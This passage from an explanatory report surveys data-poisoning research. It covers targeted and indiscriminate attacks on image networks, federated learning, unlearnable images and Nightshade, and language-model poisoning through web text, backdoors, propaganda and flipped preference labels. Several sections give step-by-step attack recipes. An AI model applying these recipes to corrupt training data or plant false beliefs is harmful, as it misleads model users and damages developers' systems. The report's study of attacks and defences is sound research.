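| Gradient matching, computed on six networks of these three types | 49% | 38% | 35% |

An attacker who does not know the victim's network can therefore compensate by preparing for several networks. Against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its models from users, Geiping and colleagues got the wrong label they wanted in one of five runs. In the other four, that label rose into the model's top five answers. This test used only one target and allowed larger pixel changes, so it shows that a black-box attack is possible but not how often it would work.

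### Why some targets resist

Gradient matching works far better on some targets than on others, as with the CIFAR-10 planes mentioned earlier. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* tests a simple way to predict which targets will be hard to poison. A defender trains clean models from 100 random starting points and records how often they classify the target image correctly over 40 passes through the data. Images that the models classify correctly early and consistently should be hard to poison.

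For planes, gradient matching succeeded 47.3% of the time on the 50 images with the highest scores and 93.8% on the 50 with the lowest. Part of this gap may come from images the clean model already gets wrong. Across all ten classes, the clean model predicted the attacker's chosen label in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and label.

A model's final confidence in the correct label, the usual measure of its certainty, did not distinguish easy targets from hard ones. In one comparison, the model's average confidence was above 99.8% for both groups of plane images, but the attack succeeded 47% of the time on one group and 91% on the other, which had been less stable during training.

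More poison only partly overcomes this resistance. For ten hard targets, raising the poisoning budget from 1% to 5% increased the success rate from 64% to 73%. For ten easy targets, attacks still succeeded 70% of the time with a budget of 0.1%. Success also depends on which wrong label the attacker wants. Among the birds in the study, the success rate averaged 60% for the hardest wrong class and 84% for the easiest.

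A second measure accounts for the attacker's chosen label. It is the size of the smallest single training step, on the target with that label, that makes the clean model predict the label. Computing it for all nine wrong classes takes 1.3 seconds, while a poisoning experiment can take well over an hour.

Both the attack and the training score used to predict its success are more reliable in some settings than others. Among 200 randomly chosen images from one class, the correlation between the score and the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, so the score identifies extreme cases better than typical ones. The score failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In one test there, the attack succeeded on 66% of the images predicted to be hardest and 25% of those predicted to be easiest. The paper attributes this to models that had not learned the classes well enough to give stable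 predictions.

This variation matters most to a real attacker who cannot choose the target. The attack may fail if a scanner has to misread one particular bag, but an attacker who can pick any of 50 bags can test them on a surrogate model and use the easiest. All the attackers in the study also knew the training data, the network's design and the training procedure.

### Ruining the whole model

An attacker who wants to lower accuracy on every input has to outweigh the clean data everywhere. In linear models, one example can tilt the entire boundary, as the SVM experiments showed. Methods developed for those models worked poorly on neural networks because many relied on mathematical properties that networks lack, and many computed poisoned examples one at a time, which takes too long for a large dataset.

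Lu and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to produce tens of thousands of poisoned images at once. Their method uses second derivatives to estimate how the victim model's weights will change in response. The damage was still small. With poison equal to 3% of the clean data, accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points for a small network on handwritten digits and by 5.5 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

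The difficulty lies in getting training to end at harmful weights, not in finding them. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) compared this attack with directly overwriting the weights of the digit network. A direct change half the size of the original weights lowered accuracy by 24.8 points. Poisoning changed the weights by more than that but lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points.

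Suppose the attacker wants training to settle at particular weights w. The gradients there must cancel out:

(1 − λ) g_clean + λ g_poison = 0

Here g_clean and g_poison are the average gradients of the clean and poisoned data at w, and λ is the poison budget. In least-squares regression, which predicts a number, a single extreme example can produce a gradient of any size, so an attacker can reach any w with even the smallest budget, as with the mean.

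In logistic regression, by contrast, an example that w already classifies correctly by a wide margin has almost no loss left, so it hardly moves the weights. No example can therefore push the weights outward along w with a strength greater than about 0.28. If the clean data pull them back with strength c, the attacker needs at least c/0.28 poisoned examples for each clean one to produce w, however extreme the poison's contents. For c = 0.028, that means 10 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones.

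This explains why many attacks have no effect until the budget passes a certain size. Small budgets are not necessarily safe, because each threshold applies to only one choice of w, and the threshold is zero if the clean data do not pull the weights back along w. Lu and colleagues also used the cancellation equation to construct attacks that did more damage than earlier ones. When λ = 1, the attacker controls the whole training set, as in research on making published data unlearnable.

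#### Random-level accuracy with 1% poison

Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, reduced a neural network to random guessing with a budget of 1%. They started from attacks on distributed training, in which a malicious participant sends a harmful gradient directly, and searched for images that would produce nearly the same gradient. At every training step, their attacker:

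1. Reads the model's current weights.
2. Computes gradients on their own data, which resemble the victim's, and records the average ḡ and the spread σ of each component.
3. Chooses a harmful gradient, ḡ − zσ, where z sets how far it departs from the average.
4. Adjusts the pixels of a few images until their gradient is close to the harmful one.
5. Adds those images to the batch that the victim is about to use.

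Bouaziz and colleagues tested this on a small image network that normally reached about 67% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the victim trained with the basic update rule described at the start of this report, 1% poison made three of four runs collapse. The poisoned images had valid pixel values but did not have to look like real photographs. The attack did less damage when the poisoned images had to stay close to real ones.

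The attack slowed the training of models that used Adam, a common rule that rescales each update, but did not ruin them. At 20% poison, accuracy peaked at 62.1% after 22 passes through the data, compared with 67.1% after four passes without an attack. The attack also did less damage to a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, than to the small network. A developer can limit the damage by keeping the best version saved during training.

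The 1% figure is the share of poison in each batch, and the attacker computes new images for every batch, so over 50 passes through the training data they would supply about half as many poisoned images as there are clean ones. They must also know the current weights, the update rule and how the victim combines gradients, although they do not see the victim's batches. Someone who posts images online and waits for a developer to collect them has none of this access. An attacker who could also change the weights, even once near the end of training, would not need poison. Bouaziz and colleagues call the scenario impractical for now.

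It is easier to imagine an insider at a data supplier having this access. In *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied organisations that cannot share private records and release artificial ones instead. Sabotage is hard to notice because the recipient cannot compare the artificial records with the originals. Liu and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets, trained generators on them, and then trained classifiers on the artificial records. The accuracy of one classifier type, a small neural network, fell by 2.9% when 10% of the labels were flipped, 4.3% at 30% and 44.0% at 50%. They conclude that small changes can do substantial harm, but most of the loss appeared only at 50%, where randomly flipped binary labels carry no information.

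### Malicious updates in federated learning

When a federated learning system uses plain averaging, a participant who sends a harmful update directly has the same power as the attacker who moved a mean with one extreme value. Bouaziz and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Blanchard and colleagues that a single malicious participant is enough. In their experiments, harmful gradients from 1% of sources reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing, under both the basic rule and Adam. Poisoned data can be much weaker than direct updates, since images that imitated the same gradients only slowed training under Adam.

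A server can defend against attacks by discarding unusual updates. Multi-Krum, an extension of the Krum rule, averages only the updates closest to others. The table shows the best accuracy the model reached when Multi-Krum was set to tolerate 10% malicious sources. "Reversed gradient" means the attacker tries to make the model unlearn at each step. "Small shift" is the ḡ − zσ attack, which Baruch and colleagues designed in 2019 to stay within the normal variation between honest updates.

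| Malicious share | Reversed gradient | Small shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65.1% | 41.7% |
| 5% | 63.2% | 15.0% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 10.4% |
| 20% | 10.1% | 9.9% |

Multi-Krum stopped the crude attack at low shares but not the subtle one. It also accepted about nine in ten of the images computed to imitate the small shift, and at a 5% share these images sharply reduced accuracy as well.

Researchers disagree about how serious this threat is in practice, partly because it depends on how many participants an attacker can corrupt. Bouaziz and colleagues tested corrupted shares from 1% to 48% of participants. They contrast their results with those of Shejwalkar and colleagues, who examined federated systems in commercial use in 2022 and considered the harm from poisoned data limited. The number of participants behind a given percentage depends on the size of the system. One dishonest member makes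 up 10% of a network of ten hospitals, while an attacker would have to control 10,000 phones to reach 1% of a system that trains on a million.

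## Altering published data so that models cannot learn from it

People who publish photographs or artwork want others to see their work, but many do not want companies to train models on it. Researchers have therefore adapted poisoning so that data owners can alter their images slightly before putting them online. The altered images look the same to a viewer, but a model trained only on them fails on unaltered images.

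### Noise that lowers the training loss

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed the best-known method. The owner adds a small change δ to each image x. Researchers call this change noise, although the owner computes it carefully. No pixel value changes by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the labels stay correct. The owner computes the noise with a surrogate model:

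1. Train the surrogate for a few steps on the images with their current noise.
2. Adjust the noise to lower the surrogate's loss on the correct labels.
3. Repeat until the surrogate makes almost no mistakes on the altered images.

This is a two-level problem like those in the previous section, except that both levels minimise the same loss:

min over θ, min over δ: L(x + δ, y; θ)

Someone who makes an adversarial example instead keeps a trained model's weights fixed and chooses the δ that maximises the loss, so that the model misclassifies the input. Huang and colleagues reasoned that training changes the weights only in response to loss, so a model learns almost nothing from an image whose loss is already close to zero.

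A ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10 with noise added to every training image classified 19.9% of clean test images correctly, compared with about 95% after training on the original images. The data's owner does not need to know which network the trainer will use, since noise computed on ResNet-18 also reduced the accuracy of three other networks to between 19% and 29%.

### The shortcut explanation

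Noise that raises the loss can also make data unlearnable, so having nothing to learn cannot be the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues computed this noise separately for each image in 20 steps, and it failed. Fowl and colleagues later made it work with 250 steps. Yu, Zhang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 6.3% with this noise in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021), below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. One version of the noise gives each image features of a wrong class, so the network probably learns to connect those features with the wrong label.

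Yu and colleagues looked for what the different kinds of noise had in common. They separated the noise from the images, gave each piece of noise the label of its image, and trained a linear classifier on it. The classifier fitted between 91.5% and 100% of the noise correctly, but only 49.9% of the clean images. The noise therefore offers a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, as when a network learns to recognise cows by the grass around them.

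To test whether a shortcut is enough to prevent learning, they generated random patterns, without using any images, that a linear classifier could easily tell apart. Adding these to CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy to 13.5%. The patterns for 100 ImageNet classes took less than three seconds to compute, compared with almost eight hours for Huang and colleagues' noise. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) also supports this explanation because it constructs unlearnable data using only linear classifiers.

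However, the shortcut does not have to be linear. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) found a counterexample in autoregressive noise, where a fixed rule computes each pixel from its neighbours. A linear classifier fitted only 39.6% of it, compared with 53.9% of clean images, yet the noise reduced a network's accuracy to 13.8%. A small two-layer network can separate this noise, so the pattern still needs to be simple.

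Networks trained on altered images can also learn features that are useful for classifying clean ones. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues retrained only the last layer of such networks on 5,000 clean images. With loss-raising noise, accuracy reached 70%, compared with 36% for a network whose other layers were random. This learning matters for privacy, but retraining the last layer is a poor way to build a classifier. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a network trained from scratch on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the training set, reached 82.6%.

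### Why partial coverage protects so little

The effect almost disappears when the training set also contains clean images. Huang and colleagues altered different shares of CIFAR-10 and compared a network trained on everything with one trained only on the clean part:

| Share of images altered | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, clean part only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 20% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
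| 40% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| 60% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| 80% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| 100% | 19.9% | – |

The shortcut doesn't help with clean images, so the network can lower its loss on them only by learning what the objects look like. When 80% of the images are altered, the remaining 10,000 clean images are enough for it to do so. The 40,000 altered images add only about two and a half percentage points of accuracy, so the noise still works for an individual owner who may want to make their own images nearly useless for training. But it does not stop the trainer from building a good model from everyone else's images.

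Protection is much stronger when it covers a whole class. When Yu and colleagues added Huang and colleagues' noise to every training image of one class, accuracy on that class fell to 2.4%, while accuracy on the other nine stayed at 94.6%. The result resembles a subpopulation attack in which the labels are correct and no clean examples of the group remain to counteract the poison.

A person's face can be such a class. Huang and colleagues altered the training photographs of 50 people in a collection of 10,575. The trained model recognised clean photographs of those 50 only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. This protection assumes that each person alters every photograph of themselves in the training set, including those posted by friends. The noise was much less effective against face verification, in which a model judges whether two photographs show the same person. The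 model had learned how to compare faces from photographs of the other 10,525 people, and it could still do so for the protected ones.

### Countermeasures to unlearnable images

A trainer who suspects noise can try to make the shortcut useless. In adversarial training, the trainer keeps changing the images during training to raise the loss, which prevents the network from relying on faint patterns. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared this with orthogonal projection, a cheaper method that fits a linear classifier to the altered images and then removes from each image the directions that the classifier uses. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images:

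| Training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.4% | 87.2% | 90.2% |
| Loss-lowering noise, different for each image | 24.6% | 85.6% | 65.2% |
| Loss-lowering noise, same for each class | 14.5% | 85.6% | 90.0% |
| Loss-raising noise | 8.0% | 85.3% | 14.7% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.8% | 84.1% | 13.0% |
| Robust unlearnable noise | 26.9% | 87.1% | 25.8% |
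| One altered pixel per image | 15.4% | 11.8% | 87.9% |

Adversarial training worked against every kind of noise here except the single-pixel change, which is larger than this training allows for. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) computed noise specifically to keep the loss low during adversarial training, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues overcame it by changing the training settings.

Simple image processing also works against this noise. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) uses JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, against fine-grained noise, and greyscale conversion against noise made of broad patches of colour. This restored average accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81.7% across 12 kinds of noise. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examined JPEG compression on poison meant to stop people from teaching an image generator a new subject from a few pictures.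 Compression replaced the computed changes with something close to random error.

The shortcut can also reveal the noise. According to *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023), a linear model can fit only 46.5% of clean CIFAR-10, so a dataset that a very simple model fits almost perfectly is suspicious.

Models trained with any of these methods are still less accurate than models trained on clean data. But an owner cannot update images that others have already downloaded, so the noise must also withstand every countermeasure invented later.

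### Nightshade

Image generators learn from hundreds of millions of captioned images, so no single owner could alter most of the training set. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) instead poisons one concept at a time, such as "dog" or "fantasy art". The poison then has to outweigh only the images related to that concept. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of concepts appear in the captions of fewer than 240,000 images each.

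The simplest attack pairs captions about dogs with pictures of cats. It needed up to 1,000 examples to work reliably, and a filter that checks whether captions match their images caught 89% of them. Nightshade hides the mismatch. To make a model draw cats when users ask for dogs, the attacker:

1. Collects real dog photographs whose captions are mainly about dogs.
2. Uses an openly available generator to produce typical pictures of a cat.
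3. Changes each dog photograph slightly, so that the generator represents it almost as it represents one of the cat pictures.

People still see a dog with a correct caption. The poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, whereas ordinary dog pictures vary widely, so their effects partly cancel out.

Shan and colleagues added poisoned images to a set of 100,000 new images and used the set to update three existing image generators. They also trained a fourth from scratch on a million images. Fifty poisoned images made 70% to 80% of the generated pictures wrong, and about 100 were enough for a reliable attack. With 200 poisoned images, poison made using one generator also worked on the others at least 72% of the time.

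These numbers depend on how much clean data is mixed with the poison. In the generator trained from scratch, the attack needed poisoned images equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. At that rate, attacking a concept with 240,000 related images would take 4,800 poisoned images. A company that updates its model on many more than 100,000 images would probably dilute the poison in the same way.

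**Spread to related concepts.** Poisoning "dog" also affects "puppy" and "husky", so users cannot avoid the damage by choosing another word. The table shows the share of wrong pictures for concepts at increasing distances from the poisoned one, as the generator's text encoder measures them:

| Distance from poisoned concept | 100 poisoned images | 300 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 85% | 97% |
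| Up to 3 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 5% | 6% |

Clean generators also get up to 8% of pictures wrong by this measure, so the most distant concepts were unaffected.

Many separate attacks can together ruin the whole model. With 250 concepts poisoned, Stable Diffusion XL produced visibly worse pictures even for concepts that nobody had targeted, and with 500 or more its output resembled random noise. But 250 attacks of 100 images each add 25,000 poisoned images to 100,000 clean ones, so 20% of the training data is poisoned.

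Shan and colleagues also tested several defences. Filters based on high training loss or on mismatched captions each found 47% of the poisoned samples and lowered the attack's success rate by less than five points. Replacing all captions with automatically generated ones lowered it by less than six points.

### Tools that strip the protection

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a more effective way to remove protective patterns from images. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains how it works. A network learns from examples to ignore an image's content and reconstruct only the protective pattern. Such patterns are more regular than natural images, so LightShed measures the reconstruction's irregularity to check whether it is a real protective pattern and, if it is, subtracts it from the image.

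The University of Cambridge reports that LightShed detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and removed the protection effectively. Shan and colleagues had argued that even a trainer who could detect the poison would have to leave those images out, which is what the artist wanted. LightShed weakens this argument because a trainer who can clean the images can use them. LightShed's developers release their code only on request and for research.

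LightShed has to be trained on examples of each protection. In user tests in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026), it did not effectively remove a protection called Mist. The paper shows that attackers don't need a specialised tool, because ordinary image generators that redraw a picture on request removed protections in eight case studies covering six schemes. In at least 87% of comparisons, participants judged that results from GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, matched the intended concept better than LightShed's. Redrawing billions of images would be expensive, but someone who wants to copy one artist's style needs to redraw only a few.

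### Protection or attack

Shan and colleagues argue that artists have few alternatives to poisoning. A website can ask data collectors to stay away, but compliance is voluntary and nobody outside the collecting company can verify it. Shan and colleagues hope that the risk of training on poisoned data will push companies to pay for licences. Artists and others downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days.

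Researchers mostly classify the same techniques by their effect. Zhao and colleagues count poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance as an availability attack, whatever the motive. By contrast, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call unlearnable data a defence and any method of learning from it an attack.

A company that discovers poison after training a model may have to return to an older one, and the first version of Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000 to train. Unlearnable images in a mostly clean dataset leave the trainer about as well off as if the owner had never published them, whereas Nightshade also damages what the model learned from other people's images, which affects everyone who uses the model. Nightshade's defenders can argue that companies avoid the poison if they respect owners' wishes, but a company may also receive poisoned images through a supplier it trusted.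 Someone who wants to sabotage a model could also use Nightshade's method.

### Disclosing poison with a watermark

Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025), in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, propose that owners add a hidden signal to poisoned images so that authorised users can recognise them. In their example, a company publishes driving footage altered with noise. An approved research laboratory receives a secret key, checks the footage and then removes the noise with the company's software.

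The key is a list of numbers ζ, one for each of the d values in an image. The user multiplies each value by its number and adds up the results. For a clean image the terms mostly cancel, leaving a total that grows roughly with √d. A watermark that changes q values by ε each, in the directions set by the key, adds qε, so q must be on the order of √d/ε for the watermark to stand out. If the owner designs the noise and the watermark together, the two can go on separate values and the key can cover only the watermarked ones. The background total then grows only with √q, and q needs to be on the order of 1/ε².

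A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. With ε = 8/255, the two estimates are about 1,770 and 1,020. Zhu and colleagues tested both designs on Huang and colleagues' noise. The detection score is the chance that a random watermarked image gets a higher total than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Values watermarked | Added afterwards: detection | Model accuracy | Designed together: detection | Model accuracy |
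|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.781 | 11.7% | 0.993 | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.950 | 11.4% | 0.999 | 9.4% |
| 2,000 | 0.999 | 9.1% | 1.000 | 10.0% |
| 2,500 | 1.000 | 10.4% | 1.000 | 88.8% |

Designing the watermark together with the noise that prevents learning makes the watermark easier to detect, but too long a watermark leaves little room for the noise, and models can learn from the data again. Adding the watermark after the noise avoids this problem but allows larger total changes to the image.

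The proofs show that a key holder can detect the watermark and that the watermark does not cancel the poison. They assume that the poison works, so they do not guarantee that the data are unlearnable or that the noise will survive adversarial training. With all constants included, 95% certainty would require more values than a CIFAR-10 image contains, so the formal guarantee is useful only for larger images. A trainer who collects the same images from the open web has no key and therefore gets no warning that they are poisoned.

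## Poisoning language models without a trigger

Anyone who can write can produce poisoned text, whereas protective noise for images takes careful computation. Language models get much of their knowledge from web pages, so an attacker can publish false claims about a vaccine, a company or a war and hope that models repeat them. A successful attack affects every user who asks an ordinary question about the subject. This is a form of subpopulation poisoning in which a topic takes the place of the subgroup.

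### How text reaches a language model

Developers train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a collection of text that can run to trillions of tokens. Many developers take text from Common Crawl, a public web archive that gathers roughly 2 billion pages a month, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). An outsider can get text into this stage by publishing a page, posting on a forum or editing Wikipedia, but cannot control which pages pass the developer's filters or when the model trains on them.

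In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example conversations that show how to answer. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, note that companies often check these examples by hand, which gives outsiders fewer chances to poison them. Preference training then uses judgements about which answers are better. Many come from paid annotators, but some developers also use votes from ordinary users.

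### Medical misinformation

Alber and colleagues tested how little false text it takes to affect a model, in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They replaced some of the text in the Pile, a popular training dataset, with AI-written medical misinformation and trained models on the result. In one attack they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with false articles about vaccines. According to the study's figures, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the attack used 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate, and it increased harmful content by 4.8%. When they replaced more of the text, the models also produced more harmful text on medical subjects that the attack had not targeted, TechSpot reports.

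The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. As with small subgroups, an average over many subjects can hide damage to one topic. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, add that the 4.8% increase came in response to adversarial prompts. That figure therefore does not measure how often a patient asking an ordinary question would get a harmful answer.

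An attacker would not need access to the developer's systems. Artsi and colleagues report that about 27.4% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources. According to NYU Langone, the hospital where members of the team work, an attacker could also hide false articles in a page's code, where a crawler could collect them but visitors would not see them.

As a defence, Alber and colleagues used a filter that compared the models' answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The filter caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of warnings that were right, was 85.7%, and the two figures imply that about one warning in five was false. Because the filter checks answers, it works with any model and does not need access to the training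 data. But it can check only claims about relationships that the graph contains.

### Favouring a product or a false belief

Zhang and colleagues tested whether poison from pretraining survives the later stages. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Three of their four attacks used a trigger. The fourth, which they call belief manipulation, aimed to change the answers to ordinary questions:

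1. Choose 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as the heights of Mont Blanc and Mount Everest.
2. Write 50 questions about each pair, and set ten aside for testing.
3. Put the other 40 into short dialogues in which an assistant always favours the same product or gives the same false answer.
4. Mix the dialogues into the pretraining data at random positions.

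Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and trained them on clean preferences. The poisoned models still favoured the attacker's choice more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California. The effect had no clear pattern with model size.

The attack counted as successful if the model gave a higher probability to a prepared sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to one favouring the alternative. This test can show a change in the model's bias, but a small shift is enough to reverse a close comparison. It also doesn't show how often the model would mention the preferred product when a user asked for advice without naming any brands.

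The attack's 4,000 training dialogues filled about 100 million tokens, so each must have appeared hundreds of times. Developers routinely remove duplicated text, so a real attacker would need much more variety. Zhang and colleagues expect this kind of poison to get past most filters because it consists of ordinary English, but that is plausible only if the attacker can avoid so much repetition.

Zhang and colleagues consider a 0.1% budget practical. Wikipedia supplies 4.3% of the training text for OLMo, the open model family whose design they copied. An attacker who could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, as estimated earlier, would control about 0.27% of OLMo's data. Reaching 0.1% would still require replacing about 2.3% of all the text in Wikipedia shortly before a snapshot, which would be a very large and conspicuous operation. They found that one attack persisted with only 0.001% of the data poisoned,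 but it used a trigger to make the model produce gibberish. They did not test attacks on the model's beliefs at budgets below 0.1%.

### Why 250 documents may not be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report a much smaller number in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number hardly changed with the size of the model or its training set. DFRLab cites this result in its warning about propaganda, but the experiments tested backdoors with triggers, and the count does not apply to poisoning that affects answers to ordinary questions.

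As in the experiment with sketches, clean examples do not counteract a trigger, because they do not contain it. But clean data already contain correct answers to ordinary questions, and a larger dataset usually contains more of them. For example, to make a model misstate the height of Mount Everest without a trigger, an attacker has to outweigh all the pages that give the correct height.

Alber and colleagues therefore assumed that the attacker needs a constant share of the data. TechSpot quotes their estimate for LLaMA 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. That is 20 times as much text as in their own experiment, so they scaled the number of articles from 2,000 to 40,000. The text would cost under $100, but the attacker would also have to place 40,000 articles where the developer collects data. The estimate is an extrapolation, and the number of articles needed could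 grow more slowly than the training data.

The number of poisoned documents needed probably depends on how much clean text covers the same topic or task. There may be almost none about an obscure village or a new company, so a few documents could be enough to plant a false claim about it, even in a huge collection. *PoisonForge* fits this explanation, since ten examples changed how models wrote poems when the clean fine-tuning data contained no examples of that task.

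### Propaganda on the open web

The best-known suspected attempt to poison chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than human readers. It called this "LLM grooming".

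A chatbot can pick up such material during training or through a web search while answering. The web search route is a form of attack on the model's input. An operator can stop it by blocking the website, but blocking does not affect what the model has already learned. Many audits do not distinguish between the two routes.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting some answers that labelled the claims as disinformation. The paper describes a second test, in which researchers put 13 prompts to each of four chatbots, four times from each of two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link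 to support a false claim.

Almost all the citations came in response to very specific questions that mainstream outlets had not covered. The paper attributes them to data voids, topics on which reliable information is scarce, and argues that successful grooming would have affected many kinds of questions. That argument is weak, because poison would also work best on topics with little honest text to compete with it, so deliberately filling a data void could produce the same pattern. The chatbots could also search the web, so the test provides little evidence of what they had learned in training.

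#### Traces in training data

DFRLab examined training more directly. It first counted how many propaganda pages Common Crawl had archived. It then tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with no chatbot training, whose training data ends in December 2023. It gave the model the opening of a known article and checked whether the model could complete it without web access.

| Source | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model |
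|---|---|---|
| An RT article on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of the Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Glassbridge, a network of pro-China sites | Many pages, but without article text in those checked | No |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, carried by Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Almost word for word |
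| English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Most pages are too recent to test |

Glassbridge failed because its sites show the article text only after a browser runs a script, and Common Crawl's program does not run scripts. The Doppelgänger result shows that even thousands of archived pages may leave no detectable trace in a model, perhaps because Meta filtered them out.

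The Pravda site had 37 articles in Common Crawl in November 2024, so its presence grew about a thousandfold in a year. If all 40,000 pages were in a single monthly crawl, they would make up about 0.002% of it. That is twice the share in the vaccine experiment, but the pages cover many topics and developers would filter them before training.

DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. The audit supports this only in the limited sense that a large model had memorised some of the propaganda and could complete an article from its opening sentence. The audit did not test whether the model would repeat the article's claims to someone who asked a neutral question, and it could not show whether the Pravda network has influenced any model through training.

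There is some evidence that state media more generally influence chatbots' answers. Rediff's *AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media* (2026) describes a study which found that state-coordinated content often appears in training data, that models have memorised distinctive phrases from it, and that its influence is stronger when users write in the state's main language. The last finding could be because a government can control a large share of the text in its national language, which leaves less other text to compete with it. State media mostly write for people, so their influence on chatbots may be a side effect rather than a deliberate attack.

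### Flipped preferences

In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers can train a separate reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Alternatively, they can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Both methods make the preferred kind of answer more likely while keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour.

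An attacker who swaps the marks teaches the model to prefer the worse answer. For each answer y, let r(y) be the logarithm of its probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the original model. DPO minimises

−log σ( β [ r(preferred) − r(rejected) ] ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and β controls how closely the model stays to the original. When training starts from the original model, both values of r are zero, and a flipped pair pushes exactly as hard in the wrong direction as it would have pushed in the right one. As the model learns the correct preference, the push from an honest pair fades, whereas a flipped pair pushes harder because the model now disagrees with it.

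*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) shows that in log-linear models, which score each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, flipping a preference label shifts the gradient by the same amount throughout training. That amount is β times the difference between the two answers' features. An attacker can therefore calculate every flip's effect in advance and look for a set of flips whose effects add up to the change they want.

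If a dataset has many more comparisons than the reward model has features, many sets of label flips have the same total effect. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, use this to replace the flips in an existing attack with a smaller set. In their experiments, the number of flips fell most when the reward model had few features relative to the size of the dataset.

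#### How many comparisons an attacker needs

*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) compares attacks with and without a trigger, both meant to make a model behave harmfully in general. With a trigger, poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough for DPO if the attacker chose the most influential examples, while random selection took 4% to 5%. Without a trigger, the attacker might need to poison as much as 25%, even after choosing influential examples, which the paper describes as impractical.

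A narrower goal should require fewer flipped preferences, because only comparisons about the chosen topic counteract them. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a training service that secretly searches a customer's data for comparisons on a chosen topic and reverses some or all of their preferences. The reward model then scores answers on that topic wrongly. However, the attacker must control the training service, and a customer who checked those comparisons by hand would see that the wrong answers were marked as preferred.

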